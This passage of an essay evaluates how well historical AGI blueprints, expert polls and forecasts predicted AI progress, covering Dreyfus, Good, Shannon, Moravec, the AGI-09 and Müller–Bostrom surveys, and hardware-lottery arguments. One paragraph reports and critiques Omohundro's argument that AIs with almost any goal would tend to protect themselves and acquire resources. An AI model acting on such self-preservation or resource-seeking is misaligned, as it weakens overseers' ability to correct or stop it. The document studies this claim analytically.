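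### Listing missing ingredients

Chollet, Marcus, Lake's group and Mikolov's group listed what people could do that machines could not. Their lists were mostly accurate and made good tests. But these researchers usually misjudged what would supply the missing abilities, because terms like "memory" and "intuitive psychology" name an ability but not a way to produce it.

Armstrong and colleagues find a similar mistake in the Dartmouth proposal. The proposal started from an informal understanding of things like language and abstraction, and from simple models of small parts of them. It assumed that the rest could be modeled in the same way, but these everyday words hid most of the complexity.

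LeCun also pointed to something that AI lacked. He named a source of training signal, though, and developers could act on that directly.

### Arguing from children and evolution

All five "wrong" verdicts on the order of abilities went to authors who argued from infancy, schooling or evolution.

The argument is older than any of these blueprints. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that evolution had needed billions of years to produce a baby but had spent only the last million on human babies. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that going from there to a baby and then a "baby Newton" would mostly be a matter of cost. Muehlhauser quotes Good's guess that this would happen in 1978 and cost 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

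People still thought this way half a century later. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) asked people at a conference to name a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. Their suggestions included machines equal to a mouse, a rat, a dog, a monkey, a toddler, and a child of seven or eight. A few respondents named AI that could match the best mathematicians or do AI research, which are much closer to the milestones laboratories now watch for.

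Reasoning from evolution was a better guide to which abilities would be hard to build than to which would come first. Brooks and Moravec were right that everyday movement is very hard for machines. But while animals that could move and eat had to evolve before any that could talk, developers had no such constraint, so they started where data was plentiful, first with photographs and then with text.

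### Deriving a design from theory

Theory was most useful for choosing what a machine should learn to do. Hutter and Hawkins both made prediction central to their designs more than a decade before GPT-3. Theory was much less useful for working out what a machine would need to run in practice. AIXI is defined without limits on computing power, and the Gödel machine requires proofs that nobody knows how to supply.

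Armstrong and colleagues also examined Steve Omohundro's theoretical argument, from a 2008 paper, that AIs with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The reviewers thought it nearly certain that this could happen, but found that the stronger claim, that it probably would, depended on several unstated assumptions. They recommended using the paper as a simplified model to compare real cases with, as economists use supply and demand curves. AIXI is useful in much the same way.

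Researchers measured scaling laws before anyone had a solid theory of why they held. A funder in 2020 could have learned far more from them than from AIXI, which started from theory.

### Diagnosing why current methods fail

Critics were often right about why a method was failing and wrong about what would replace it. The best example is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI when he attacked the field in a 1965 paper, "Alchemy and AI". He argued that programs of the day could not cope with ambiguous language, that people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise things, and that early successes in AI kept leading to grand claims and then disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient". Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but changed his mind after reading the paper.

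Dreyfus's proposed solution held up much worse. He wrote that nothing could yet be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people should think about "non-digital automata", but today's models run on digital chips.

Brooks and Lenat each identified a real problem but proposed a solution that didn't solve it. Brooks saw that symbolic AI was in trouble and turned to robots. Lenat saw that expert systems were brittle because they knew so little, and turned to hand-written knowledge. Studying a failure can teach a researcher a lot about the method that failed but very little about the many alternatives.

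Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, came closer to identifying the solution. In 1961 he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components would share the work and no single component would have an easily described job. This describes a neural network fairly well, although neural networks turned out to run well on ordinary computers. In 1963 he expected that, without a breakthrough in neurophysiology, simulated nerve cells would produce no spectacular results for a decade or two. He was right about the wait, but the breakthrough came mostly from computing power and data.

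### What other experts preferred

Most researchers never publish a blueprint, so the people who do might have unusual views. Two polls give some idea of what others thought.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 of the 21 were doing AI research. A strong majority favoured an integrative design that would combine several approaches. The survey also offered seven single approaches: neural networks, evolutionary learning, nonlinear dynamical systems, mathematical theory, probability theory, logic that allows for uncertainty, and a large store of knowledge written by hand. Probability theory led these, but none had strong support from more than a few people. A few respondents were very optimistic about robotics, while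 the rest thought AGI probably didn't need it.

The form also asked what difference $100 billion a year would make, though a typing error sometimes changed the amount to $1 billion. Most respondents expected no big payoff, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that their predicted dates moved by only a few years. Several thought the money would slow research, for instance by turning scholars into administrators, and several mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), adds that respondents especially doubted the value of concentrating money on a few approaches.

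They may have been right about 2009, when nobody knew what to spend $100 billion on. Companies later concentrated huge sums on one approach, and it worked. The list of approaches didn't mention data or computing power, so nobody could vote for two of the main causes of later progress. Ben Goertzel was building an integrative design, and the conference may have attracted people who agreed with him.

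Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013, as AlexNet was changing the field, and published it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They received 170 replies to 549 invitations: 72 from two AGI conferences in Oxford, 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29 from the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 26 from a Greek AI association. They asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could tick as many as they liked. The table groups the 17 options by kind.

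| Kind of approach | Share of respondents who ticked each option |
|---|---|
| Studying the mind and brain | 47.9% cognitive science; 42.0% algorithms found by neuroscientists; 29.0% brain emulation |
| Combining designed parts | 42.0% cognitive architectures |
| Learning networks and scale | 39.6% neural networks; 37.3% faster hardware; 35.5% large datasets |
| Bodies | 34.9% embodied systems; 4.1% robotics |
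| Evolution and swarms | 29.0% evolutionary methods; 13.6% swarm intelligence |
| Logic, probability and theory | 21.3% logic; 20.7% algorithmic complexity theory; 2.6% Bayesian nets |
| Something else | 32.5% a method nobody knows yet; 23.7% another method that somebody already knows; 17.8% no method at all |

Only about 14 more people ticked cognitive science than neural networks. The percentages add up to 473.5, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes, and a tick for neural networks did not imply much confidence in them. The totals don't show how many people ticked neural networks, hardware and data together, the combination that led to the progress. If the three choices were independent, about 5% of respondents, or nine people, ticked all three.

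Brain emulation divided the groups more than anything else. In the AGI group, 46% chose it, while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group supplied about two thirds of the votes for brain emulation, so a different invitation list would have changed its rank. Bostrom had co-written the roadmap for brain emulation, and he and Müller hosted the AGI conferences, which may have drawn people who liked the idea.

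One respondent complained in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* that the form had no box for machine learning in general. Another wanted to tick a combination of logic, swarms and evolution. Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the particular options and said they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts rather than produce well-founded predictions.

Multiple-choice polls can at least show which ideas were respectable. Respondents in both polls favoured combining parts and drawing on the study of the mind, which suggests that the losing blueprints were fairly typical of their time. But scale was not a fringe idea either, since more than a third of the second group chose hardware or data.

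### Earlier studies of AI predictions

Armstrong and colleagues used 257 predictions made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for AI. Leaving out dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' forecasts and 27 for non-experts', so expertise made no visible difference. More than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. This roughly fits research on expert judgement, since experts do well when they repeat a task often, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts, and forecasting general AI allows little of that. The group also studied five famous predictions closely and concluded that models predict better than intuition, which agrees with the better record of input trends here.

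Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that such collections of forecasts cover a narrow range of people and periods. Of the 65 forecasts in a related set, 46 came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews. Only three dated from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three extrapolated from trends in computing power. Some notorious quotations are also doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

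Lenat and Markram were too optimistic, but many of the errors found in newer studies of AI forecasts were underestimates of progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 resolved questions from a tournament on existential risk. Participants underestimated language models on three tests, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other topics, underestimated them most. Forecasts over about a year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found a median forecast of 40% on the FrontierMath test, against a result of 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%.

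Expert surveys remain unreliable for distant dates. In a 2023 survey described in the RAND report, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that hardly seems enough to explain a 69-year gap.

### Hindsight and selection

Anyone who scores these blueprints already knows what happened, which makes some of them look better than they did at the time. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the Dartmouth proposal deserved more trust in 1955 than Dreyfus's paper did ten years later, because leading experts wrote the proposal and Dreyfus was an outsider. Muehlhauser guesses that Dreyfus's paper would have been persuasive in 1965, but admits that nobody can read it now without knowing how the next 50 years went.

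Fixing the questions beforehand only partly solves this problem. Of the 72 verdicts in the table other than "undecided", 33 are "partly right", and a stricter or more lenient scorer could change many of those 33.

The effect of selection is easier to check. The last five blueprints in the table are there largely because scaling worked. If they are removed, only two of the 20 remaining claims about the source of progress are right, Moravec's and LeCun's. The good record of predictions from input trends then depends mostly on Moravec, since Kurzweil used the same method and did worse. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which has no row in the table, also relied on faster machines and failed. The poor results on dates and the order of abilities don't change, because the five removed blueprints made no claims about either.

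The other gap is that mainstream researchers rarely published plans for general AI, so their views are mostly missing. They might not have scored better. Müller and Bostrom report a vote at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. Asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of voters chose more than 50 years and 41% chose never.

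### Money and chips

In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue more broadly that today's leading systems also reflect business models, infrastructure and political priorities, and that nobody should treat their success as inevitable.

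Hooker is largely right that chips help determine which ideas succeed. Neural networks needed graphics chips that companies had developed for video games, and the transformer beat the LSTM partly because it makes better use of them. But special hardware was not enough to make rival approaches succeed. Japan built fast machines for logic and the Human Brain Project built large machines with neuron-like chips, but neither led to comparable progress.

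Money doesn't explain well how neural networks got ahead, because much of it went to other approaches at first. Cyc cost about $200 million and the Human Brain Project about €600 million, while AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips. Neural networks got their really large budgets after they had produced results, and that money has since widened the gap. Nobody has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a successor to Soar, so nobody knows how good one could be, although it isn't obvious how a system of rules would turn the computing that money buys into ability.

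This objection is a good reason not to call the losing designs unworkable. It is a weaker reason to change the verdicts on where progress came from, because predicting that partly means predicting which chips will exist and what people will pay for. Moravec and Hanson at least treated cheaper hardware as part of the question.

### An unfinished path

A design that lost out to others between 2012 and 2026 could still supply something that general AI needs. Neural networks are the best precedent, because anyone filling in a table like this one in 1975 would have marked them wrong. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks had serious limits, and funding for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing", according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser cites.

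Lenat's and Markram's deadlines have passed, and language did come before household chores, so those verdicts can't change. The verdicts on the surviving parts of the blueprints are less secure. Unlike Hawkins's HTM, leading models still don't learn continuously. They also need far more text than a child does, and robots are still clumsy. Any of these problems might lead researchers back to an old idea, or require one of the unknown methods that almost a third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents selected.

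This is more likely if general AI is further away. If it takes until the 2050s, researchers could easily revive an old design or find a new one. The RAND report notes that some credible forecasters expect general AI within one to four years, which would leave little time for either unless AI systems do much of the research. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten found only one sharp change in the trends since Cotra's forecast, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and did not consider it a new approach.
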